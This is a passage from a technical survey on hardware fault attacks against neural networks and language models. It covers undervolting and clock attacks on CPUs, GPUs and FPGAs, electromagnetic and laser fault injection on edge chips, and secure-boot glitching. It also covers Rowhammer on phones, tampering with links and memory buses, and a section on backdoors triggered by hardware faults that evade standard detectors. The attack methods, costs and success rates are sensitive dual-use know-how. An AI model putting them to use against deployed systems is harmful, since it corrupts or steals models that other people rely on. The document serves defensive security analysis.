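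Both methods have to act before a row's activations reach the number that flips bits in neighbouring rows, and that number may change over time. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) examined 160 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips to find out whether it does. If a manufacturer measures a row once, when the number happens to be high, and sets the limit just below the result, the protection could act too late when the number is lower. A lower limit is safer but causes more refreshes.

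Hardware could also store a cryptographic checksum with the data to detect changes that ordinary ECC would miss. Researchers have proposed this for page tables, which are much smaller than a model's weights and more dangerous when corrupted. These protections have to be built into new memory or processors, so they can't protect cards already in use. For those, the available defences are ECC, the IOMMU, and keeping untrusted programs off the GPU.

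## Can software make a processor miscalculate by changing its voltage or clock?

ECC protects data in memory, but software can sometimes make the processor miscalculate with that data. Processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed, and a bad combination of the two causes arithmetic errors. Researchers have exploited this on CPUs and GPUs, though the attacker generally needs administrator rights. The neural networks they attacked were small image classifiers, not language models.

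### Why a late result is a wrong result

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. At each tick, small storage cells called registers send their values into a circuit such as a multiplier. At the next tick, other registers store the circuit's output. If the signal is still travelling through the transistors at that moment, the registers store a wrong value, an error called a timing fault.

A faster clock leaves less time between ticks, and a lower voltage makes the transistors switch more slowly. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) gives a common approximation in which the switching delay is proportional to V / (V − Vₜ)^α, where V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and α is a constant between 1 and 2.

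A hypothetical circuit with Vₜ at 0.3 volts and α at 1.5 needs 0.80 nanoseconds to produce its result at 1 volt. At 1 gigahertz, the clock ticks once per nanosecond, so the result arrives in time.

| Voltage | Clock | Time the circuit needs | Time between ticks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | 1.00 GHz | 0.80 ns | 1.00 ns | Correct |
| 0.8 V | 1.00 GHz | 1.06 ns | 1.00 ns | Too late |
| 1.0 V | 1.40 GHz | 0.80 ns | 0.71 ns | Too late |
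| 0.9 V | 1.15 GHz | 0.91 ns | 0.87 ns | Too late |

In the last row, either change alone would be harmless, but the two combined cause an error. Software therefore has to consider voltage and clock speed together.

The stored value may be the previous result or a mixture of old and new bits. A register can also get stuck briefly between 0 and 1, from which it could settle at either value. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which voltage and clock disturbances produced identical faults.

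Manufacturers leave a safety margin between a chip's normal voltage and the lowest voltage at which it works. As that margin shrinks, the chance of a fault grows exponentially, so a chip can go from reliable to error-prone over a small range of voltages, and it crashes just below that range.

### Who controls the voltage

Software can control a processor's voltage and clock because adjusting them saves energy. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to the clock frequency and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20 percent cuts this power by 36 percent at the same frequency. Processors therefore lower both when there is little to do and raise them when the load increases.

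On a server, the operating system, the hypervisor or the GPU driver controls the voltage and clock settings. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues point out in *Plundervolt* that a customer's virtual machine should never have access to these settings, and they found no real configuration that allowed it. On a personal computer, the owner can change them with a free tuning program.

Like other attacks that need administrator rights, this one matters mainly in confidential computing, where the hardware protects a customer's memory from the administrator but may still let the administrator manage the power.

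### The attacks on CPUs

The first attacks targeted encryption keys. Murdock and colleagues describe CLKscrew, a 2017 attack that raised the clock speed of a Nexus 6 phone to extract keys from TrustZone, a protected area that even the phone's operating system is not supposed to read. VoltJockey, in 2019, changed the voltage instead. *Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that VoltJockey worked on ARM processors and later on Intel ones.

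Plundervolt attacked Intel's SGX, which runs programs in encrypted areas called enclaves. Privileged software outside an enclave could make multiplications inside it go wrong by briefly lowering the processor's voltage. Murdock and colleagues could not get additions to fail, probably because a multiplier has a longer chain of transistors. Encrypting the memory did not prevent this, because the error happened inside the processor before the result reached memory.

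The team recovered encryption keys and made programs with no bugs use wrong memory addresses, but did not test a neural network. A CPU running a language model mostly performs multiplications, but it normally uses different instructions from the ones tested, so it is unclear how easily those multiplications would fail.

The attack also needed adjustment for each machine. Two chips with the same model number could behave differently, and the voltage dropped after an unpredictable delay. The one Xeon server chip the team tried did not respond to the voltage setting.

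Intel (2019) rated the problem as high severity and listed five generations of Core processors and some Xeon models as affected. The company released firmware that locks the voltage to its default setting. This blocks the software attack, but someone with equipment attached to the circuit board could still disturb the voltage. In a support page last reviewed in May 2026, Intel says that the problem matters only when SGX is on, and that it knows of no real-world attacks that use it.

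### What Lightning did on GPUs

Qiu and colleagues applied this kind of attack to neural networks on GPUs. They assumed a cloud where security software keeps the hypervisor out of customers' memory but still lets it control the GPU driver. NVIDIA's driver let them set the voltage and clock speed separately, so they could combine settings that were each within the permitted range but unsafe together.

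The tests used three consumer graphics cards, the GeForce MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. The targets were four image classifiers that recognized handwritten digits, small photographs or faces.

Faults at random moments lowered accuracy by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the GTX 1650. The team then searched for the intermediate values that mattered most, and timed up to ten faults to occur while the GPU was computing those values. Average accuracy fell from about 98 percent to 31 percent when they chose the faults separately for each image, and to 37 percent when they used the same faults for all images. In a separate test, they made a digit classifier give a wrong answer of their choice 68 percent of the time.

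These effects are large, but the attacker needs more than the paper's assumptions suggest. According to the paper, the attacker can't see the victim's weights or structure, but finding the sensitive values means calculating how each one affects the model's error, which requires a copy of the model. The timing also came from trial runs of the same model on the same GPU.

The experiment's "cloud" was a set of containers on Windows PCs, with no data-centre GPU. A small classifier does the same calculations in the same order for every image. A busy language-model server handles prompts of different lengths and often combines requests from several users, which would make the right moment to cause a fault much harder to predict.

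Omidi and colleagues found that steady undervolting does little harm. They ran an RTX 3090 at its lowest stable voltage and repeated a multiplication a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the fraction part of the 32-bit results, and a trained classifier was about as accurate as before. Random faults also had a weak effect in *Lightning*. To do serious damage, an attacker has to leave the stable range briefly at the right time, without crashing the GPU.

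Qiu and colleagues suggest that the GPU itself should reject unsafe combinations of voltage and clock speed. A check in the driver would not be enough, because their attacker controls the driver.

### How a neighbour can lower the voltage on a shared FPGA

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. Some cloud providers offer FPGAs for running neural networks, and researchers have proposed letting several customers use one chip at once. One of those customers could lower the chip's voltage without control over its power settings.

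The customers' circuits are separate, but *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) explains that they often share a power supply network. If one circuit suddenly draws a lot of power, the voltage drops for its neighbours too, and their results may arrive late.

In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) tried this on a PYNQ-Z1, a development board that stood in for a cloud FPGA. They attacked LeNet-5, a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 96.17 percent accuracy. The attacker had no access to the network's design, inputs or outputs, so the attacking circuit measured small changes in the shared voltage to detect when each layer was running.

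The attack needed thousands of brief voltage drops during the most sensitive layer to lower accuracy by up to 14 percent. Drops at random times lowered it much less. By comparison, DeepHammer lowered one image classifier's accuracy to chance by flipping two bits in its weights.

Luo and colleagues also examined the chip's arithmetic blocks separately. Some faults produced apparently random numbers. Others made a block return the correct answer to the previous calculation because the new answer wasn't ready. These late answers did less damage in a layer that adds up many products, since a product that arrives one step late can still end up in the same sum. Language models do a lot of this addition, which might make them more tolerant of late answers, but the experiment did not include a language model.

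| Attack | Device | Access the attacker needs | Effect on a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoltJockey | ARM and Intel processors | Privileged software | Not tested, aimed at encryption |
| Plundervolt | Intel Core processors with SGX | Administrator rights | Not tested, aimed mainly at encryption |
| Lightning | Three GeForce GPUs | Hypervisor or administrator | Average accuracy of image classifiers fell from 98 to 31 or 37 percent |
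| DeepStrike | PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board | A circuit on the same chip | Accuracy of a digit classifier fell by up to 14 percent |

Later work uses the same weakness in other ways. *FLARE* (2025) describes voltage faults that send one customer's circuit to another customer's part of the chip during setup. Another FPGA attack, Deep-Dup, corrupts weights on their way into the chip.

All of this depends on customers sharing a single FPGA, which may be uncommon. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) still describes such sharing as a subject of "active interest".

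### How an arithmetic fault differs from a changed weight

A multiplication error affects only one calculation, so an attacker who wants a model to keep malfunctioning has to keep causing faults. The weights stay correct, so checking them won't reveal the attack.

The error can outlast the calculation if it gets into the cache of past tokens. In *ReaLM* (2025), Xie, Zhao and colleagues simulated errors in Llama 2 7B and found that errors did more damage when introduced while the model was reading the prompt than while it was writing the answer. Errors during reading corrupt cached values that the model uses for every later token.

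Arithmetic faults are also hard to target, because a drop in voltage affects a large part of the chip at once and a GPU does thousands of multiplications in parallel. The attacker can choose when to cause a fault, but has little control over which multiplications fail or which bits change. A Rowhammer attacker, by contrast, can look for a memory cell that matches a particular bit of a particular weight.

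ECC in DRAM does not detect these faults. The memory controller calculates the check bits when it stores a value, so if the processor sends it a wrong product, the check bits will match that wrong product.

On-chip buffers are a partial exception. They use SRAM, which holds each bit in a small circuit while the power is on. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *CREATE* that a lower voltage can flip these bits too. A wrong weight in a buffer spoils every calculation that uses that copy, until the chip replaces it. Manufacturers can give buffers their own ECC, but arithmetic circuits are harder to protect because they produce new values. The chip can do each calculation twice, which doubles the computation, or compare checksums before and after a matrix multiplication.

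### What is known about language models

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no deliberate attack on a language model through software control of voltage or clock speed. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) caused faults in language models while the models were running, but they used a physical pulse and had physical access to the device.

Other recent studies simulate accidental errors, often to find how far designers can lower the voltage to save energy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B and found that the models were most sensitive to errors in two matrix multiplications per layer, the last one in each of the layer's two main stages. The results of both go into normalization, which rescales a whole list of numbers according to their overall size.

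Suppose a list has 4,096 numbers with a typical size of 1, and an error turns one of them into 1,000. Llama normalizes the list by dividing each number by the root mean square, which the error raises from 1 to about 16. The other 4,095 numbers, which were correct, therefore shrink to about a sixteenth of their proper size.

Other parts of the models tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors could do serious harm.

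*CREATE* found the same weakness in a language model that plans tasks for an agent in the game Minecraft. The planner worked well at error rates up to about one wrong bit in ten million, but at higher rates it was much less tolerant of errors than the smaller network that carried out its plans.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) goes down to individual GPU instructions, but it too studies injected faults without an attacker.

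These simulations may not match what an undervolted GPU does. Xie, Zhao and colleagues put their errors mainly in the high bits of whole-number results, because timing faults often affect those bits. On the real RTX 3090, nearly all the flips were in the fraction bits of floating-point results, where they do little harm. The difference could come from the number format, or from Omidi and colleagues keeping the card within its stable range. Testing a language model on a GPU just below that range would help settle the question.

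## How exposed are edge AI chips and phones?

Software attacks on voltage and clock speed need administrator rights, but someone who holds the device can disturb the chip directly. This matters most for edge AI, which runs neural networks on phones, cars, cameras or robots instead of servers, because anyone can buy a phone and open it, while data centres keep strangers away from their machines.

The attacker may be the device's owner, who might want to copy the manufacturer's secret weights or bypass a restriction on a locked device. Thieves and repair technicians can get hold of other people's devices. All of them can repeat an attack without limit, so a method that works once in 200 attempts may be good enough if a failure only forces a restart. They can also practise on a second device of the same model. The damage is usually limited to one device, unless the attack reveals something that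 all the devices share, such as a decryption key.

### Glitches, pulses and lasers

Voltage and clock glitches, produced by equipment attached to the device, cause the same timing faults as the software attacks. An attacker can time them well, but they disturb every circuit on the same supply or clock. Voltage glitching often requires soldering a wire to the circuit board and removing the small capacitors that steady the supply. To glitch the clock, an attacker must be able to change its signal, which is difficult on chips that generate their own.

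A small coil just above the chip emits an electromagnetic pulse that creates brief currents in the wiring. These currents can change stored bits or make the processor skip an instruction. The pulse passes through the chip's package, but the coil must be so close that the device's case usually has to come off.

A laser is the most precise tool because it can flip a single bit. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that did this on chips with features of 90 and 45 nanometres, with some limitations at 45. Today's phone processors have much finer features, so one spot of light would cover many transistors. The attacker also has to remove part of the package to expose the silicon.

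| Method | What it disturbs | Precision | Equipment and skill | Must the attacker open the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Everything on one supply line | Good in time, poor in space | $50–600, soldering | No |
| Clock glitch | Everything on one clock | Very good in time, poor in space | $50–600, close knowledge of the chip's timing | No |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Wiring and storage near the coil | A small area, but not a single bit | $4,000 to over $10,000, patient searching for sensitive spots | No |
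| Laser | Transistors under the spot | A single bit on older chips | $500 to over $50,000, laboratory skills | Yes |

Liu and colleagues estimated these prices, and home-made equipment can cost much less. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes a $300 pulse bench that corrupted data in DRAM and flash memory.

### Single pulses on an AI accelerator

The most detailed test of a commercial edge AI chip used the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB stick that runs neural networks. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) removed the stick's casing but left the chip's package intact. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, which sort images into 1,000 categories.

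The team first ran about 16,000 trials to find sensitive spots, then ran 1,536 trials at one of those spots with fixed settings. In each of the later trials, the stick classified 512 images and received one pulse, either during classification or while idle just before it. Each row of the table shows the outcome of 256 trials.

| Model and moment of the pulse | No clear change | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
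|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, working | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, working | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, working | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

To separate lasting faults from passing ones, the team kept running the model after the pulse without reloading it. If the next run on the same image gave the normal answer, the fault had passed. In 18 to 31 percent of trials, depending on the row, accuracy fell below 5 percent and stayed there until they reloaded the model. Reloading always restored the model, so the pulse had changed loaded data rather than damaged the chip.

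The "small change" column mixes lasting and temporary changes. But an idle stick has no calculation to disturb, so a pulse at that moment can only have an effect by changing stored data. By that reasoning, VGG-11's 60 small changes in the last row were also lasting, and more than half of the pulses in that row left the model altered.

The idle results also mean that checking a model only when it loads is not enough. After a collapse, the stick kept returning answers, so the program using it received no sign of the fault. A device failure is much easier to notice because the stick stops responding until someone turns it off and on again.

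These rates apply to a spot the team chose for its sensitivity. When they tried 2,750 random positions on the idle stick, only three caused a collapse. They tested only one stick, so an attacker might have to search again on another. They also did not run an equally long series without pulses, but daily checks showed no drift in normal accuracy, so accidental errors are an unlikely explanation for hundreds of collapses.

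The attacker would have little control over the result. The team could not tell whether the pulses hit weights, program instructions or settings. In 12 of the 22 collapses they recorded in detail, the model gave every image the same label, but the label changed from one collapse to the next.

### Why the number format matters

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared four number formats. They loaded four image classifiers, piece by piece, into a 4-megabyte memory chip and fired one pulse at each piece. They then read the damaged weights back and ran the model on a desktop GPU. This gave them 352 models, each with one damaged piece.

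A pulse changed roughly 6 to 7.5 percent of the bits in a piece, whatever the format. The floating-point models almost always collapsed because changed exponents turned some weights into enormous values and others into "not a number", a code for an invalid result that makes any sum including it invalid too. In 32-bit floating point (FP32), about 1.3 percent of the weights, or some 13,000 per piece, became invalid.

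Integer weights can't become enormous or invalid, but the integer models were also vulnerable. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with two floating-point versions of VGG-11 for comparison.

| Model and format | Undamaged | First piece hit | Middle piece hit | Last piece hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 22.2 |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
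| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2 | 0.1 | 65.0 | 20.2 |

The paper's abstract says that VGG-11 in INT8 keeps around 70 percent accuracy, but this is true only when the pulse hits the middle of the model. Most of the middle is one very large layer, and a pulse changed only about 0.6 percent of its weights, so the layer's size helped preserve accuracy along with the INT8 format.

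INT4 was at a disadvantage because the same 4 megabytes hold twice as many INT4 weights as INT8 weights, so each pulse damaged a larger share of the model. An attacker's pulse would also damage a larger share of an INT4 model on a real device. But the memory chip in this experiment had no ECC and was not part of an AI device, so the results are better evidence about the formats than about how easily a pulse could reach a model in a phone.

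### A fault as a secret trigger

If the attacker has already tampered with the model, a pulse can activate a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. The trigger is usually a pattern in the model's input, but in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used a hardware fault.

Researchers tested a fault attack on a Cortex-M4, a small processor common in appliances and sensors, running classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. They first found a fault that reliably changed one byte of the network's intermediate values. Then they altered the model, through its training data or directly in its weights, so that the wrong byte would lead to an answer they had chosen.

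Electromagnetic pulses caused the fault needed to trigger the backdoor in 13 to 34 percent of attempts on the digit models and in 6 percent on a photo model. Voltage glitches, tested on a second board, caused it in 32 percent of attempts when aimed at an input pixel and in nearly 100 percent when aimed at intermediate values. The backdoor worked every time the fault occurred. A model without the backdoor kept its normal accuracy after the same fault.

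Standard detectors look for triggers in the input, so they mostly missed a backdoor triggered by a fault. In the digit model, all four detectors tested detected an ordinary one-pixel backdoor, but only one detected the version triggered by a fault in the second layer. None detected that version in the photo model.

However, Hommes and colleagues assume an attacker with extensive access, who can alter the model before delivery, practise on an identical board and later get close to the victim's device. In the experiments, the program signalled when the target operation began, but a real attacker would have to work this out from the chip's power use or radiation. For a language model, a secret phrase would be a far easier trigger than a fault. A fault is better mainly when the attacker can't control the input or expects someone to inspect it.

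### Attacking the device as it starts

An attacker who wants to copy or replace a model may do better by attacking the device's startup. Most phones and many edge devices use secure boot, in which each piece of startup software checks the signature of the next before running it. If a fault makes the chip skip one of those checks, the attacker can run their own software.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip found in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes infotainment systems. NVIDIA had left a test program in the chip's permanent startup code and disabled it in products for sale. A well-timed voltage glitch turned the program back on, and it accepted any code the researchers sent.

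The first two successes came after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once the team knew when to trigger the glitch, it worked within ten seconds, usually in less than two. They extracted the protected startup code and the keys for later stages.

An attacker with this much control could load different weights and probably copy the original ones, although the experiment did not involve a neural network. A small implant could repeat the glitch whenever the device starts. NVIDIA confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips are vulnerable and said that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures, which the team did not test.

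Phone hardware has a similar weakness. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) describes an electromagnetic attack on Android's secure boot, carried out on a smartphone development board with an older ARM processor. The attack succeeded in 83 of 15,000 attempts, or about once every 15 minutes. That rate would protect a device well against a thief with little time, but not against its owner, who can keep trying until the attack works.

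*Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) criticizes phone security for putting many protections in the operating system but giving much less attention to faults in the hardware. Phones released since then may be harder to attack.

### Apps that flip bits in a phone's memory

An app installed on a phone can attack it without anyone opening the case. Phones use LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM that is also vulnerable to Rowhammer. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016) describes Drammer, a 2016 attack that let an ordinary Android app flip bits and gain root access. According to Liu and colleagues, Drammer used only standard features of the phone. It exploited the predictable way Android reuses memory to place sensitive data in weak cells.

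Manufacturers later added target row refresh (TRR) to phone memory, but this did not prevent all bit flips. *TRRespass* (2020) reports that a simplified version of its attack flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones with LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X memory. Phones of the same model can contain memory from different manufacturers, so a result from one phone may not apply to others of that model.

LPDDR4 chips may also have on-die ECC, which hides most single flips. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found fewer single flips in LPDDR4 than in DDR3 and DDR4, but more groups of two or three in the same block of data. This makes it harder to change one chosen bit without changing others nearby, but it doesn't prevent less precise corruption.

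Both 2020 studies predate most phones that can run a useful language model. Many of those phones use LPDDR5, which neither study covers, so its resistance to fault attacks remains an open question. As on servers, an attacker who gains root access doesn't need to flip bits in individual weights.

### What carries over to language models?

The classifiers in these experiments are much smaller than language models. The largest, VGG-11, takes up about 130 megabytes in INT8, while a language model with eight billion four-bit weights takes up 4 gigabytes. A phone's processor can't hold that much on the chip, so the phone keeps the weights in external DRAM.

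A pulse at the processor could therefore corrupt only temporary copies of the weights. Damage to instructions or settings could last longer, as may have happened on the Neural Compute Stick. To change the stored weights, an attacker would have to disturb the memory chips, or add a small board that disturbs the connection to them. The 300-dollar bench shows that a pulse can corrupt DRAM, but not how much of a model such a pulse would damage.

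If a pulse damaged 4 megabytes of such a model as heavily as in *The Weight of a Bit*, it would change about 6 in every 100,000 of the model's bits. That is a fifth of the rate in Liu and Chen's experiment, where most copies of a small language model survived random flips. But the damage would be concentrated in one place, and the model could still collapse if that place included weights for an outlier channel, where activations are unusually large.

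Four-bit formats limit how far a fault can move each weight, but one damaged byte corrupts two weights. These formats also rely on floating-point scale factors, which are vulnerable too. If every 32 weights share one scale, a model with eight billion weights has 250 million scales. Breier and colleagues used one scale for a much larger set of weights and did not study damage to the scales, so their INT4 results may not predict how a model with many small groups would behave.

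The biggest difference is that a language model repeats its calculations for every token, often thousands of times in a conversation. This gives an attacker many chances to hit a particular operation. Hitting a particular token is harder, because the attacker has to know how many tokens the model has already generated.

Hommes and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which a clock glitch interrupted the last step of a classifier and made it put every input in the first category. Language models use a similar step to choose the next token, but phones and laptops run it with different code on far more complex processors.

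Direct evidence is scarce, though in *FATCAT*, Horvath and colleagues disturbed running language models with a physical pulse. The success rates from the stick and the Cortex-M4 come from image classifiers and don't transfer to a language model on a phone, laptop or robot. An attacker who only wants to stop a robot can cut its power, so a fault attack makes sense mainly when the attacker needs the robot to keep working with wrong instructions.

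### How manufacturers can protect devices

Secure boot can reject an altered model file if the signature covers the model as well as the software. It can't detect changes made after loading, and a fault attack can also target the signature check. Manufacturers can make checks harder to skip by repeating the important ones and by choosing "pass" and "fail" codes that differ in many bits. Bittner and colleagues saw most of these measures in leaked startup code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1, but not in the X2.

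Sensors can shut a chip down when its voltage drops suddenly. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one supply line monitor another, although the sensor may miss some glitches because of their shape. An electromagnetic pulse disturbs only a small area, so a chip may need separate pulse detectors.

For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested covering the sensitive parts with resistant epoxy or fixed metal shielding. This slows an attacker down, but someone who needs to break only one device could move the chip to a custom board.

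Software can also repeat a calculation and compare the results. Hommes and colleagues protected the step that copies input data by running it twice with different random numbers mixed in. The check raised an alarm on 21 percent of 500 further pulses, and no fault got through. Two matching faults could still defeat it, and repeating every calculation in a language model would take far more time and battery power than repeating one copying step.

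Encrypted memory stops an attacker from reading the weights directly off the memory chips. It also makes precise changes difficult, because one flipped bit typically turns a whole 16-byte block into random data when the processor decrypts it. That block could hold 32 four-bit weights, so the attacker can still do damage. Detecting the change requires a cryptographic checksum in addition to encryption. Neither measure helps if the fault occurs inside the processor after decryption, as it did in Plundervolt.

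## Can data be corrupted on its way between chips?

Researchers have corrupted data in transit on two kinds of connection. On a shared FPGA, one customer's circuit made the wrong weights arrive in another customer's neural network. On servers, small boards attached to the memory bus sent reads and writes to the wrong addresses. Neither experiment involved a language model. Other attacks on the memory bus only read data, but they can still steal the keys that protect a model.

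### What travels over each link

Loading a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each sends 140 gigabytes over PCI Express (PCIe), the link from the server to the GPU. After that, the link carries little more than requests and answers.

NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, is in steady use while the model runs. If several GPUs split every layer, they usually have to combine their activations twice per layer. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte activations per token, that is 160 exchanges of 16 kilobytes, or about 2.6 megabytes per token.

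The shortest links are inside the GPU's package. They connect the GPU to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and, in NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre chips, join the two dies that make up the processor. The weights cross the HBM link again for almost every token, so a fault there could do a lot of damage. But an attacker can't put a board between these parts, because the manufacturer has sealed them into one package.

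| Link | Language-model data it carries | Usual protection against accidental errors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bus, between main processor and main memory | Weights for every token if the model runs on the main processor, otherwise mainly during loading | ECC, sometimes a checksum |
| PCIe, between main processor and GPU | Weights during loading, then requests and answers | Checksum and resending |
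| NVLink, between GPUs | Activations, and gradients in training | Checksum and resending |
| Network between servers | Activations or cached tokens if the model spans servers, and gradients in training | Checksum and resending |
| Links inside the GPU package | Weights for every token, activations | ECC for HBM, varying designs between dies |

### Why a checksum doesn't stop an attacker

Fast links make occasional errors, so the sender adds a checksum to each packet. One simple way to calculate it is to treat the packet as a single number, divide it by a fixed number and keep the remainder. The receiver does the same calculation and requests the packet again if its result differs from the checksum. The sender keeps a copy for this purpose until the receiver confirms that the packet arrived intact.

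For example, suppose the packet is 1,000 and the fixed number is 97. The remainder is 30. If noise turns the packet into 1,008, the receiver calculates 38, which doesn't match the 30 sent with the packet, so it requests another copy.

Real links use a binary version of this division, called a cyclic redundancy check, often with a 32-bit result. A 32-bit check misses random damage in about one of every 4.3 billion damaged packets. An attacker who damaged 1,000 packets a second with electrical interference would get one through undetected about every 50 days. The constant resending would slow the link long before then.

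The check doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the packet, because the rule for calculating the checksum is public. A device in the middle of the link can replace 1,000 and its remainder, 30, with 1,008 and 38. It doesn't need to know the original number, because adding 8 to the packet also adds 8 to the remainder, which goes back to zero after 96. Cyclic redundancy checks have an equivalent property.

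Like ECC, a checksum can't detect a value that was already wrong when the sender calculated the checksum. Some network equipment calculates a new checksum before it forwards a packet, so an attacker who controls that equipment can change the data and the new checksum will still match.

### Hiding data and detecting changes

Encrypting a link, like encrypting memory, doesn't necessarily reveal changes to the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that altering encrypted traffic can cause silent errors, though they consider it highly improbable that an attacker could predict the result.

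That is too optimistic for the type of encryption they describe, AES-GCM, if the receiver doesn't also check for changes. AES-GCM hides data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit in the decrypted data. An attacker who knew where a weight of 0.5 was in the encrypted data could flip its top exponent bit and make it enormous, without being able to read the data.

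Authentication reveals whether the data was changed. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a tag from the encrypted data, and the receiver calculates its own tag with the same key. If the tags differ, the GPU rejects the data and reports an error. An attacker could recalculate a checksum for altered data, but can't produce a matching tag without the key.

An attacker could also record a valid packet and resend it later. During loading, for example, this might put one layer's weights where the next layer's belong. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both ends count the messages, and each message's encryption depends on its number. The receiver uses its own count, so an old packet fails the check.

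An attacker who tampers with an authenticated link can still stop the service. NVIDIA does not intend its confidential computing to prevent such denial-of-service attacks. For a model's users, though, a stopped service is usually safer than one that keeps running with altered weights.

### Weights that arrive twice

*Deep-Dup* (2020) describes an attack on an FPGA that two customers share. The victim's neural network stores its weights in off-chip memory and loads them into an on-chip buffer in small groups, normally one per clock tick. As in DeepStrike, the attacker's circuit briefly lowers the shared voltage.

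The lower voltage disturbs the transfer, so a group can arrive twice. For example, the buffer might receive groups A, B, B and D instead of A, B, C and D. The weights in outside memory are still correct, but the network uses B in place of C until the chip fetches those weights again.

The attacker searches for the groups of weights whose replacement does the most harm. The attacker doesn't choose the new values, but they are weights from the same model, so they are less likely to stand out than the enormous numbers an exponent flip can produce.

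A checksum for each group would miss the duplicate, because the second copy of B matches B's own checksum. Numbering the groups, or using one checksum for the whole transfer, would catch it. PCIe numbers its packets partly for this reason.

*Deep-Dup* attacked networks that classify images or detect objects. A language model on an FPGA would also have to load most of its weights from external memory, and would reload them for each token, giving an attacker many chances. The same attack wouldn't work on GPUs, because they don't let customers build their own power-hungry circuits.

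### Splitting a network across edge chips

A device with several small AI chips can also divide a network's layers among them. In *AFarePart*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to assign the layers so that faults would do less harm. They simulated two accelerator designs, Eyeriss and SIMBA, with three image classifiers.

The test software gave each of the lowest four bits of a 16-bit number a 20 percent chance of flipping. With these faults in both the weights and the inputs, AlexNet, an older image classifier, scored 41.5 percent when an existing tool assigned the layers and 69.2 percent when AFarePart did. The improvement is 27.7 percentage points, not 27.7 percent as the abstract states.

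Debnath and colleagues mention voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses as possible causes, but their experiment is weak evidence about attacks on links. The simulated flips represent noise in general, and the model doesn't separate errors on a link from errors in memory. The optimizer also doesn't account for the time and energy that the links use.

Flipping only the four lowest bits also favours the defender, because it changes a 16-bit integer by at most 15 steps out of 65,536. An attacker who could alter data between two chips would have no reason to leave the higher bits alone. Assigning layers to more reliable chips may help with random noise, but it wouldn't stop someone from changing the data on purpose.

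### Boards on the memory bus

Most research on deliberate tampering between chips concerns the memory bus and mainly targets confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data and provides attestation, a signed report of what hardware and software is running. The customer can check this report before sending anything secret.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the bus still leaked information because the processor encrypted the data but not the addresses. Someone with physical access could therefore see which parts of memory a program used. The attack did not alter any data, and it required expensive equipment. Later attacks did more with cheaper equipment.

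BadRAM, from 2024, gives the processor false information about a memory module. Each module has a small chip that stores a description of it, including its size. If the chip on a 16-gigabyte module lists 32 gigabytes, the processor uses twice as many addresses as the module has room for, and two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The processor guards one of them as part of the customer's protected memory, but the attacker can reach the same cells through the other.

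The attacker can then copy encrypted data and later put the old version back. The equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek. The team used BadRAM to break AMD's SEV-SNP protection, which encrypts whole virtual machines, and to fake attestation reports.

Some machines are vulnerable to BadRAM even if the attacker has no physical access. According to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024), some manufacturers leave the description chip unlocked so that software can control coloured lights on the module. An attacker with administrator rights could then rewrite the description from software. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the problem as medium severity and lists control over firmware updates as another way to carry out the attack.

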